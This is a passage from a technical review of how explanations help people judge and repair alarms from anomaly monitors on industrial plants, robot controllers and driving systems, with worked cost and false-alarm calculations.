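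Explanations can lead reviewers to accept more false alarms, an effect called over-reliance. In a study that includes only real faults, this effect would look like an improvement. Suppose a reviewer receives 9 real and 100 false alarms. Without explanations, she accepts 7 of the real ones and 20 of the false ones. With explanations, she accepts 8 real and 30 false. If the study counted only the real alarms, her accuracy would appear to rise from 78% to 89%. But the share of accepted alarms that are real would fall from 26% to 21%, and she would send engineers to investigate ten more false alarms.

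A controlled study of whether explanations help reviewers sort alarms needs both real and false alarms with known causes, and should report the results for each separately. One group of reviewers would see the alarm and the sensor readings, and another would also see the explanation. Both groups need the same readings, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra data rather than the explanation. At Boxberg, for example, the dashboard showed the plant's alarm messages next to the anomaly, which could help operators even without any explanation of the monitor.

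Another group of reviewers could receive explanations that name signals at random. If they also accept more alarms, the explanations make alarms more persuasive without helping reviewers judge them. Researchers should also record decision times, since explanations that halve reviewing time without changing accuracy would still be useful.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn technical output into a short report, which is easier to read than a table of attributions. *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) uses one to explain alarms from industrial control systems. The monitor is a set of rules about how the plant should behave, such as "an open valve should increase the flow" or "the tank level should change in line with the inflow". It scores how badly the readings violate each rule and records how long each violation lasts.

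The language model, GPT-5-mini, receives only a structured summary of this record. The summary lists the violated rules, how long the violations have lasted and which parts of the process they affect. The model has to cite the rules it bases its explanation on, so an operator can check each claim against the monitor's output. This should reduce invented claims, although a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from the right rule.

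Kampourakis and colleagues report 4 false alarms on the industrial dataset HAI, compared with 328 for Isolation Forest, a common anomaly detector. On another dataset, BATADAL, the figures were 21 and 127. These results come from the rules and the record of past violations. By design, the language model cannot change any detection decision, so it can neither remove a false alarm nor suppress a true one. It can affect false alarms only through what operators do after reading its explanations.

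The restricted input also limits what the language model can discover. Suppose engineers replace a valve but nobody updates the rule that describes it. The monitor reports that the valve is open without the expected flow, and the language model may write a convincing explanation involving a blockage that doesn't exist. The readings did violate the rule cited in the explanation, so checking the citation wouldn't reveal the mistake. The operator would need evidence from outside the monitor, such as the maintenance log or an inspection of the valve.

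The system can also produce explanations when there is no alarm, because the score that triggers the language model may be set lower than the alarm threshold. If operators act on these explanations, their workload could rise even though the monitor's false-alarm count stays the same.

Researchers could test the written explanations by giving one group of operators the list of violated rules and another group the same list with the model's text, then counting how many real alarms each group accepts and how many false ones it dismisses. If a language model were allowed to dismiss alarms itself, researchers would need to count the true and false alarms it removed, as with the rule filter of Himmelhuber and colleagues. The test should exclude alarms used to write the model's instructions and include faults that those instructions don't mention.

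## Alarms about a learned controller

An alarm has more possible causes when the monitored system includes a learned controller. Suppose a robot's gripper closes just short of a bowl and the monitor raises an alarm. The camera may have shifted, or a worn joint may have stopped the arm early. The controller may have estimated the bowl's position incorrectly, or located it correctly and closed the gripper too soon. The alarm may also be false, if the robot was about to open the gripper and succeed on the second try. These cases can look the same to someone watching the robot.

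Feedback makes the source of an alarm harder to identify. Each action changes the next camera image, which the controller uses to pick its next action. A small early error puts the arm in a position that was rare in training, where the controller is more likely to make further errors. Soon the images, the actions and the controller's internal activations can all look abnormal, wherever the problem began.

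Engineers also have no correct answer to check a single action against. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that sets a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the car in front. An engineer can't tell whether one acceleration command was wrong, only that the car got too close after a long sequence of commands.

### Naming the controller's internal features

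MIND, the robot monitor of Ahmed and colleagues, is meant to distinguish between a controller that misjudged the bowl's position and one that closed the gripper too early. It starts from the activation x, the list of numbers that one layer of the controller computes for one position, such as a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or a part of the next action. A single number in x rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each quantity over many of them. MIND separates these quantities with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates x as a sum of learned directions:

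x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Each direction uᵢ is a feature, αᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term makes the approximation accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. For OpenVLA, a controller with seven billion parameters, x has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at once. On one group of tasks, the autoencoder leaves about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained. An explanation can't include anything the controller represents only in that fifth.

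The autoencoder trains without labels, so its features have no names at first. The researchers drew up a list of concepts in advance, some describing the scene ("bowl grasped") and others the coming action ("gripper closing next"). The simulator records when each concept is true. A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires (precision) and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (recall). The feature must also fire at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall.

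The researchers then repeated the check on attempts they had not used for naming, including an OpenVLA task that was new to every part of MIND, and many names passed. When they applied the same rule to OpenVLA's individual neurons, or to features from an untrained copy, no names passed. This is good evidence that the features reflect something the controller learned.

However, the rule's two limits are very unequal, so an active feature is strong evidence that its concept is true, but an inactive one may be weak evidence that it is false. A feature named "bowl grasped" could stay inactive in 95% of the cases where the robot is holding the bowl. Several features often share a name, which reduces the problem, but many of MIND's explanations depend on features that never became active.

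### Splitting the score among concepts

In the linear version of MIND, the score s is a weighted sum, with weights wⱼ, of numbers zⱼ that describe each named feature's current and recent activity. If z̄ⱼ is the average of zⱼ over successful attempts and s̄ is the score of this average state, then

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

The decomposition leaves no remainder because the score is a weighted sum. Adding the terms for all features with the same concept name gives that concept's contribution to the alarm. Shapley values with z̄ as the baseline would give the same result.

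Suppose the monitor used only two numbers. "Gripper closing next" is normally active in 10% of frames and has a weight of 4, and "bowl grasped" is normally active in 50% and has a weight of −3. In a failing attempt, the first has been active in 60% of recent frames and the second in none. Their contributions are 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2 and −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5, so the score is 3.5 above average.

Suppose the second feature actually fires when the gripper hides the bowl from the camera, which nearly always coincided with a grasp when the features were named. The contributions are still 2 and 1.5 and still add up exactly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the controller never registered a grasp. The split is exact whatever the features are called, so it can't show that their names are right.

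Two details of the method could cause this problem in practice. First, the naming rule can ignore activity below 10%, 20% or 30% of a feature's maximum, but the monitor counts any activity above zero. A name that is reliable for strong activity may therefore be unreliable for the weak activity that contributed to the alarm. Second, the baseline is an average over whole successful attempts. Early in any attempt, before the robot could have reached the bowl, "bowl grasped" is below its average and can raise the score even if nothing is wrong.

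In one failed OpenVLA attempt to pick up a black bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the rise in the score, and a forward movement for 13%. No feature for a grasped bowl became active. From this record, a language model wrote a short note reporting that the controller had decided five times to close the gripper. But the largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which indicated only that the controller was in an unusual state.

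### Detection and false alarms

The table compares monitors that use the named features with monitors that use the full activations. The first number is the AUROC, which measures how well the score separates failed attempts from successful ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The number in brackets is the share of successful attempts with a false alarm.

| Controller and task | Full activations | Named features |
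|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

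Replacing the activations with named features reduced accuracy only slightly. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the halved false-alarm rate amounts to about three false alarms in 88 successful attempts instead of five. Named features also raised the share of failures detected on these tasks from 95% to 99% and cut the median delay between the start of a failure and its detection from 25 steps to 10.

That result came from a monitor based on decision trees, whose score is not a weighted sum, so the exact split doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't apply to the best OpenVLA monitor, which takes the largest of three scores, one of them from a tree model. An operator who wants the exact explanation has to use the linear monitor.

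Results on the real robot were much weaker. Each task had only eight successful attempts, so a single false alarm means a false-alarm rate of 13%, and the uncertainty ranges for both monitors in the table include chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to short recordings, because the operator stopped the robot about two seconds after an attempt went wrong. The best of several alternative monitors detected 8 of 11 failures on the pot-and-lid task and raised one false alarm.

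### Did the named concept cause the failure?

To test whether a controller acts through a named feature, the researchers fixed the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and let the simulated robot run. On OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. Fixing an "up" feature, for example, raised the share of upward steps from 14% to 100% and left the arm 22 cm higher after 20 steps than it would otherwise have been. Fixing other features, or adding a random direction of the same size, raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

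On π0.5, strengthening a feature moved the arm opposite to the direction in the feature's name. The feature named for +x movement is active when the controller is about to move that way, but fixing it at a high value reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. Other methods of predicting the movement from the activations showed the same reversal, so Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the name is correct and the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Even so, an engineer who tried to correct the robot's movement by strengthening the named feature would make it worse.

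These tests show that some features affect the arm, but not that any of them caused a recorded failure. The 14 concepts don't include closing the gripper, which was the main named concept in the black-bowl alarm. A direct test would be to reset a failed attempt to the moment before the gripper closed, hold the "gripper closing next" feature at its normal level for that stage, and see whether the robot then picks up the bowl. Changing an unrelated feature by the same amount would be a control.

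The study compares its explanations with the actual failures. In simulation, the language model's note gave the right failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record was right for 16. Yet 85% to 89% of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record, so most errors in naming the failure type came from the record. Ahmed and colleagues think the list of concepts was too short to tell some failures apart.

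Unreliable features caused errors on the real robot. Features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it, and the notes confused a lid that was never picked up with one that was not put down properly. For the cups, the model described only one or two of the eight successful attempts as normal, so an operator couldn't have used those notes to dismiss a false alarm.

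### Driving monitors based on heatmaps

Researchers had earlier examined driving controllers with heatmaps, which mark the parts of a camera image that most affected the steering. Engineers usually inspect heatmaps after a failure, but some monitors use them to predict failures.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network to estimate a steering network's error from that network's saliency heatmaps alone. They produced the training heatmaps with a deliberately undertrained steering network, because a good one makes too few errors to learn from. They counted an error of more than five degrees as a failure. At steering angles of up to 30 degrees, the predictor caught 42% of failures, compared with 18% for one trained on the camera images. Between 60 and 90 degrees, both caught 68%. The paper gives no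 false-alarm rates, so part of the difference could come from one predictor raising more alarms.

ThirdEye, a later monitor, needs no examples of failure. It reduces each heatmap to a single number and raises an alarm when this number is higher than normal driving would produce. The best version measures how much the heatmap changes over time. ThirdEye was meant to catch defects missed by monitors that check the camera images. SelfOracle, for instance, uses an autoencoder to check whether an image looks familiar. A badly trained controller can drive off a familiar road, and SelfOracle would raise an alarm only if the view had become unusual.

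*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with two measures of the controller's uncertainty. The first, a deep ensemble, trains several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as the score. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The test recordings came from a driving simulator and contained 265 failures, some in bad weather and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty controllers. The table gives averages for warnings one to three seconds ahead.

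| Monitor | Failures detected | Alarms that were real | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 105 times that of deep ensembles |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

Heatmaps revealed defects in the controller. In the tests with faulty controllers, ThirdEye detected 95% of failures and SelfOracle only 57%. But 57% of ThirdEye's alarms in those tests were false, compared with 35% of SelfOracle's. The ensemble of five detected 92% with no false alarms. Its networks were newly trained and sound, so they probably disagreed because the faulty controller had steered the car into unusual positions. If so, their disagreement would show that the car was in trouble, but not that the controller was the cause.

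An ensemble's score also doesn't show what in the image mattered. An engineer could use an ensemble to raise the alarms and compute heatmaps only for the frames around each one, where the extra running time would hardly matter. Grewal and colleagues didn't test whether heatmaps used this way help people recognise false alarms.

### Finding the faulty weights

To repair a controller, an engineer needs to know which of its weights to change. SpectAcle, a method by Lyu and colleagues, adapts a technique for finding bugs in ordinary software, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. Every decision uses all of a neural network's weights, so the method first has to identify which ones mattered.

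The engineer writes down a rule that the system must obey, such as a minimum distance between two cars, and runs a set of tests. For a failing test, the program keeps only the controller's decisions before the rule was broken. At each time step, it calculates the impact of each weight:

impact = | (w × a) / (sum of |w × a| over all inputs to the same neuron) × ∂y/∂h |

Here w is the weight, a is the value it multiplies, h is the neuron's output and y is the controller's output. The first factor is the weight's share of the neuron's input, and the second is the neuron's effect on the final decision. The weights with the largest impact in each layer count as "used" at that step.

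The program then counts how often each weight was used in failing tests (F) and in passing tests (P), and how often it was not used in failing tests (N). The best of five formulas for suspicion was

½ × [ F / (F + N) + F / (F + P) ]

In a small example from the paper, one test passes and another fails. The second of two weights is used in one of the four steps of the passing test and in all three steps before the failure. The program scales the failing test to the same length as the passing one, so F = 4, N = 0 and P = 1, and the second weight scores ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9. The first weight is never used in the failing test and scores 0. A variant that emphasizes decisions shortly before the violation did better in most comparisons.

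Lyu and colleagues tested the method on controllers for a car's speed, an engine's fuel supply, a steam condenser and a water tank. They altered one to five weights at a time, which gave 6,067 faulty controllers that each still passed between 10% and 90% of their tests. They then measured what share of the altered weights appeared in the list of suspects as the list grew to 20% of all weights. With the variant's best setting, the average share ranged from 15% to 61% across the 13 combinations of controller and rule, compared with 10% for random lists. For 11 of the 13, more than 90% of the listed weights were unaltered on average. Much of this was unavoidable, because a list of 50 weights can contain at most five altered ones.

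For 12 faulty controllers, the researchers searched for better values of the listed weights. Eleven then passed every test, and the twelfth improved from 53% to 82%. The researchers chose the shortest lists that contained all the altered weights. An engineer couldn't do this without already knowing which weights had been altered. Running the tests and locating the fault took about nine minutes on average.

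SpectAcle assumes that the controller caused the violations. If a faulty distance sensor caused them instead, SpectAcle would still produce a ranked list of weights, so an engineer has to rule out the sensors and the machine first, for example by replaying the same tests in a simulation with accurate sensors. The largest controller in the study had 675 weights, so the results don't show whether the method would work on one as large as OpenVLA.

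### Perturbing the actions

A list of weights doesn't describe what the controller did wrong. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) try to describe this in terms of behaviour in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their method applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

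The program runs the controller many times and adds a small random change δₜ to each action before carrying it out. The total reward Y then varies from run to run, partly because of these changes. The program looks for a single summary Z of the states and actions that accounts for the variation through a simple relation:

Y = αZ + constant + noise

The method learns how to calculate Z from a run and how a set of changes δ to the actions should shift Z. A summary is good if changing the actions and then summarising the run gives about the same distribution of Z and Y as shifting Z directly in the simple model.

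Suppose a controller has to swing a pendulum upright, and the random changes raise the reward when they strengthen the first few pushes but have little effect when they alter later ones. The summary would then depend mainly on the early pushes, which suggests that the controller starts too gently. Because the program made the changes, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation in ordinary recordings, where strong early pushes might occur only when the pendulum starts in an easy position.

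Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems, any two summaries that fit exactly differ only in scale and starting point. The proof doesn't guarantee that an exact summary exists, and in practice the program finds an approximate one. They applied the method to a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, and report that it revealed biases and failure patterns in the trained controllers.

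The summary explains why some runs go better than others, so it can't by itself identify the cause of a single alarm. Small changes to the actions show only what happens near the controller's current behaviour, and they could be dangerous on a real machine. An engineer could adapt the method to a monitor by replacing the reward with the anomaly score. If the changes that raise the score don't reduce the reward, the monitor may be reacting to harmless variations in behaviour.

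### When an alarm is worth acting on

Knowing whether an alarm is true doesn't settle what the robot should do next. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation with two robot controllers, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA). The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and controller every 8 or 10 steps, then returned to the saved states and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all.

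On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. In 14 of these failures, there was a point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases anything it is holding and backs away, raised this to 34. The last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220. One simple monitor, which measures how long the arm has been nearly still, raised its alarms on failures at step 133 on average. By then it was usually too late to rescue the attempt, so a true alarm could only save the time the robot would have spent failing. With a deliberately weakened controller, the recovery script did harm, reducing the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41.

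The remaining response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. To find when this is worthwhile, let the cost of a reset be 1 and the cost of a step be c. A share p of attempts fail. The monitor raises an alarm in a share d of these, and a false alarm in a share f of the attempts that would have succeeded. Let C be the expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor.

A failed attempt leads to a reset and a new attempt with or without the monitor. A true alarm at step t₁ therefore saves only the steps left until the failure would have ended at step T₁, which are worth c(T₁ − t₁). A false alarm at step t₂ adds a reset and a new attempt, at a cost of 1 + C, but saves the steps left until the attempt would have succeeded at step T₂. The monitor breaks even when the savings equal the losses:

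p × d × c(T₁ − t₁) = (1 − p) × f × [ 1 + C − c(T₂ − t₂) ]

Solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate that the monitor can afford:

f* = [ p / (1 − p) ] × d × c(T₁ − t₁) / [ 1 + C − c(T₂ − t₂) ]

For the simple monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, the failure rate p was 13.7%, and the share of failures caught, d, was 87.9%. The researchers assumed that a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. A true alarm then saved about 0.09 resets and a false one wasted about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 true ones. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen its threshold to give 5%.

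In 1,000 attempts, this monitor would raise about 121 true alarms, which would save 11 resets, and 63 false alarms, which would add 78. Although two-thirds of its alarms would be real, the operator would do better to ignore them all. At the same detection rate, about 93% of the alarms would have to be real for the monitor to break even. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3% to break even.

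The result depends heavily on the costs. If an unstopped failure also causes damage equal to the cost of one reset, and an alarm always comes in time to prevent it, the break-even rate rises to about 11% and the same monitor would be worth using. More frequent failures also strengthen the case for a monitor. On weakened controllers, one of the other monitors cost less than never intervening in three of six tests. On the two ordinary controllers, none of the monitors clearly did, even when an alarm triggered the recovery script instead of a reset.

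Standard measures of detection would have led to a different choice. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of them to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor. This was partly because every failure in the study ran until the time limit, so attempt length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored only the early part of each attempt, the simple monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The OpenVLA failures used to test MIND also ran to the limit, so its high scores there may partly reflect attempt length. However, MIND raised its alarms much sooner than a rule based only on length.

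Explanations could make a monitor worth using if they helped a reviewer dismiss false alarms before the robot resets. For the simple monitor on OpenVLA-OFT to break even, the reviewer would have to dismiss about 86% of the false alarms and keep every true one. If she also dismissed one true alarm in ten, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall from 1.01% to 0.91%, and the time the robot spent waiting for her decision would lower it further.

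## Using explained alarms to repair the monitor and the system model

Removing the cause of a recurring false alarm would save a reviewer more time than dismissing the alarm every week. The cause may be in the monitor, a sensor, or the system model (the equations, rules or simulations that describe how the plant should behave). An explanation can suggest where to look, but an engineer needs other evidence before changing anything, because a repair that removes false alarms can also make the monitor miss real faults.

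### From an alarm to a change

The engineer first saves what she needs to reproduce the alarm, including the readings around it, the score, the threshold, the monitor's version, and the explanation with its baseline. If a later alarm has a different explanation, she can tell from these records whether the plant or the software changed.

She then writes down a suspected cause and what else should be true if she is right. For example, if she suspects that the monitor was never trained on a pump start, the alarm should follow every start and clear by itself. The score and the explanation come from the same model and can't confirm each other, so she checks her prediction against evidence the monitor did not use, such as a maintenance log, a manual reading or a sensor outside its inputs.

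She chooses a change only after that. She then runs the old and new versions on the same recordings of normal operation and known faults, and counts the false alarms removed and the faults that only the new version misses. She did not use any of these recordings for the repair. If she has few recorded faults, she can add simulated ones.

| Cause of the alarms | Evidence from outside the monitor | Change | What the change could hide |
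|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode missing from training | Operating log | New training data or a mode variable | Faults that occur only in that mode |
| Isolated noise | A second sensor stays steady | Persistence rule | Very short faults |
| Bad sensor | Manual reading | Maintenance of the sensor | Nothing, if the monitor stays the same |
| Harmless ageing | Inspection | Updated reference for normal | Wear that is still getting worse |
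| Misleading correlation | Running the two parts separately | Changed inputs or explanation-guided retraining | Failure of a link that was real |
| Wrong system model | A measurement that contradicts the model | Corrected equation, rule or simulation | Faults that match the new prediction |

A persistence rule, such as the one in MIND, raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row. If noise pushes 1% of windows over the threshold independently, three in a row will exceed it about once in a million windows. Real noise often lasts for more than one window, so the reduction in false alarms is usually smaller. A three-window rule also delays every true alarm by two windows and misses any fault that lasts only one or two.

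### A pump start missing from the training data

The following case uses invented numbers. A monitor predicts a flow from a pump's on/off state. The pump ran continuously during the training week, so the model learned that a running pump delivers 10 litres per second. The monitor takes a reading every ten seconds and raises an alarm when the flow differs from the prediction by more than 3 litres per second.

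In service, the pump starts 40 times a month. A soft starter brings it up to speed gradually, so the flow reads 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10. The first four errors (10, 8, 6 and 4) exceed the threshold, so every start causes a false alarm.

An attribution would identify the flow meter, and a counterfactual would raise the flow to 7, but a blocked pipe would produce the same explanations. The timing is more informative, because all the alarms begin at a pump start and clear within 40 seconds. The engineer finds no starts in the training data, so she checks the level of the tank that the pump fills, which the monitor doesn't use. In the first 50 seconds, the tank should gain 250 litres if the flow really rises steadily, less if a pipe is blocked, and about 500 if the flow reaches 10 at once and only the meter is slow. It gains 250, so the starts are normal.

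She considers three repairs: raising the threshold to 10, ignoring the first four readings after a start, or giving the model the time since the start and retraining it on recorded starts. The retrained model would predict 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the threshold would stay at 3.

| Test | Original monitor | Threshold of 10 | First four readings ignored | Time since start added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
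| 40 normal starts | 40 false alarms | none | none | none |
| Blockage cuts a steady flow to 5 | detected | missed | detected | detected |
| Broken starter: flow jumps to 10 within ten seconds | alarm | missed | missed | detected |
| Outlet valve opens ten seconds late | alarm | missed | detected | missed |

All three repairs remove the 40 false alarms. With the higher threshold, even a complete loss of flow would not set off an alarm. Ignoring the first readings hides the broken starter, which could damage the pipes with a pressure surge. The retrained model detects that fault but misses the late valve, because the flow is never more than 2 below the expected value. The original monitor raised an alarm for both start-up faults, but it also raised one at every healthy start, so the operator had no reason to investigate.

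The engineer could add the time since the start and also lower the threshold to 1.5 during starts. This would detect the late valve, provided that healthy starts vary by less than 1.5. She would need recordings of more starts to find out. If she had tested the repairs only on normal data, all three would have looked equally good.

### Images flagged for the wrong reason

A correct alarm can also show that a monitor needs repair. If the monitor flags a defective part because of something unrelated to the defect, it may miss the same defect in the next part.

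Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, looked for such cases in photographs of hazelnuts and screws. They trained an autoencoder on flawless objects, together with a second network that judged whether the autoencoder's output looked real. The anomaly score is the largest single-pixel difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. The monitor flagged 62 of 70 defective hazelnuts and 3 of 40 good ones, and 97 of 119 defective screws and 10 of 41 good ones. The researchers chose the threshold on these same test images, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

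They explained the results with SHAP and LIME. For LIME, they divided each photograph into 100 regions, replaced random sets of regions with the reconstruction, and measured the effect on the mean squared error. They then compared the highlighted area with a mask of the true defect, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. For each image, they used the cutoff that gave the best overlap, so the choice of cutoff can't explain a poor match.

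In four examples, the monitor correctly flagged a screw although the strongest attribution was in places without a defect. In one of them, both attribution methods gave the damaged thread a low share of the attribution. A test that counts only correct alarms would record all four as successes. For a hazelnut with a cut in its shell, both methods highlighted the top of the image, where the reconstruction was poor.

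These cases do not quite prove that the monitor used the wrong evidence. The alarm depends on the worst pixel, whereas the explanations concern the squared error over the whole image. A slightly blurred border could contribute most of that error while the worst pixel lies on the defect. Locating the worst pixel would settle the question. LIME also adds little here. Replacing a region changes the total error by exactly that region's error, so the share LIME gives each region is essentially its summed reconstruction error.

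In another case, the explanation method was at fault. LIME highlighted a hazelnut's border instead of a small hole, and the result improved when the researchers drew the regions around the hole. They could do this only because they knew where the hole was. The comparison also requires a defect, so it can't be used to assess the 13 false alarms on good objects.

Rashid and colleagues diagnosed the problem but did not test a repair. One might divide each pixel's error by its usual error on flawless objects, so that a border the model always blurs counts for less. This would work only for objects photographed in the same position, and it could make real defects at the border harder to detect.

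More training data may not help a monitor that relies on the wrong features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues name this problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. They found it in several kinds of anomaly detector and traced it mainly to the detectors' structure, which kept them from picking up the relevant features no matter how much data was available. They suggest combining detectors with different weaknesses. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that the effect is widespread in models trained without labels.

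### Retraining guided by an explanation

When the training data do cause a misleading correlation, an engineer can use the explanation to tell the model which inputs to ignore. She marks pairs of signals that have no physical connection and adds a penalty to the training objective:

minimise Σ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)² + λ Σ (∂x̂ₖ/∂xⱼ)²

The first sum is the usual reconstruction error. The second covers the marked pairs and grows when the model's value for signal k depends on signal j.

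Suppose pumps A and B both ran whenever a tank was low during the training week, although only the tank level controls B. A linear model predicts B as a × A + t × T, where T is 1 when the tank is low. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. If both weights are ½ and B later runs without A while the tank is low, the model predicts ½, which gives a squared error of ¼. Penalising the dependence on A leads to a = 0 and t = 1, which fits the training data equally well and removes the false alarm.

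The engineer has to be right that the pumps are unrelated. If a safety interlock should keep them running together, the retrained model can no longer detect when the interlock fails. She also can't use a new attribution to show that the repair worked, because training has forced A's share towards zero. To test the repair, she needs recordings in which the pumps run separately, with and without faults.

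### Correcting the system model

An alarm can also mean that the plant is working properly and its description is wrong. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) presents a method for finding the assumptions behind such a mismatch. It needs a model of what one system expects, a more detailed model of what the other does, and a list of conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, looks for a sequence of events that satisfies both models and all the conditions. If none exists, the method finds conflicting conditions and removes them one at a time, starting with those the engineer has given the most weight, and the removed conditions form the explanation.

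In their example, a wind park orders a turbine into normal operation, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The statements involved are:

- the park has ordered normal operation
- a turbine that receives this order must operate normally
- the wind speed is above 100 metres per second (an unrealistically high value)
- a turbine must adjust its blades when the wind is above that speed

These four statements can't all be true. The program removes the one about the wind speed and reports strong wind as the explanation. Dropping the rule about adjusting the blades would also have resolved the conflict, but the program can't drop it because the method treats the park's expectations as fixed.

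The engineer should probably correct the second statement, since it makes no exception for dangerous wind. It could require normal operation only when the wind is below the limit. That would stop the alarm, but the park's model would then also treat as normal a turbine that kept adjusting its blades because its wind sensor was stuck at a high reading. The retest should include a stuck sensor, and the new rule could compare the sensor's reading with those of neighbouring turbines.

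In tests by Alkhiyami and colleagues, the program found the conflicting conditions in this example and in a traffic model with up to ten vehicles. They did not correct a model and then measure whether the alarms changed. The calculation took 0.2 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states and 72 seconds for one with 31. They consider it too slow to use during operation, but it would be fast enough for an engineer reviewing an old alarm.

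The same reasoning applies to a numerical simulation. If the simulation has predicted too much flow every time a certain valve opens since the plant was new, a wrong value for the valve's resistance is a likely cause. If the difference began last Tuesday, a blockage is more likely. Fitting the resistance to this week's readings would remove the alarm in both cases. Inspecting the valve would show whether to correct the simulation or clear a blockage.

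Researchers have also proposed software that keeps such models up to date. *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins* (Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann) describes a digital twin, a software counterpart of a machine that exchanges data with it. The twin stores cases, each with a problem, the actions to take and the expected result. When no case fits, it adapts the most similar one and keeps the new version if it solves the problem. *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jha, 2021) suggests using operators' feedback and counterfactual explanations to update a model of the system's surroundings. Both papers propose a feedback loop without testing it. Michael and colleagues note that an ageing car uses more fuel than its design predicts. A twin that learned the higher figure would plan trips better, but it might also treat the extra fuel use from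 a leak as normal.

### Repairs with measurements before and after

In the clearest published example of a repair based on an explanation, Han and colleagues corrected Kitsune's traffic statistics and removed nearly all of its false alarms. The other repairs with measured results did not rely on attributions or counterfactuals, so they show what a repair can achieve but not whether an explanation helps in choosing one.

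Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, repaired a monitor for a neural network that guides a vehicle around a laboratory track. One simple form of this monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in training and raises an alarm when a neuron leaves its range. Tiny changes in lighting could set it off. Cheng widened the stored patterns to include every value that a neuron could reach if the input changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of normal cases, while detection of darkness, ice and a construction site stayed roughly the same. The new monitor is guaranteed to raise no alarm for any input within Δ of a training image, so it would also miss a fault that changes the image that little. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely gave any warning.

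#### Adding reviewed images to the monitor

Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested a full feedback loop on 15 kinds of object and surface. Their monitor, PatchCore, stores numerical descriptions of small patches from normal images. It scores a new image by its most unusual patch, measured by the average distance to the nine nearest stored patches. When a reviewer labels a flagged image as normal, the program stores any of its patches that differ enough from those already stored. The correction takes effect without retraining.

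The researchers corrected the monitor on one set of images and tested it on another, because the corrected images become part of the monitor and testing on them would give almost perfect scores. For a monitor that started with ten normal images, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a monitor with the full training set. They significantly improved the monitor in 12 of the 15 categories and harmed it in none.

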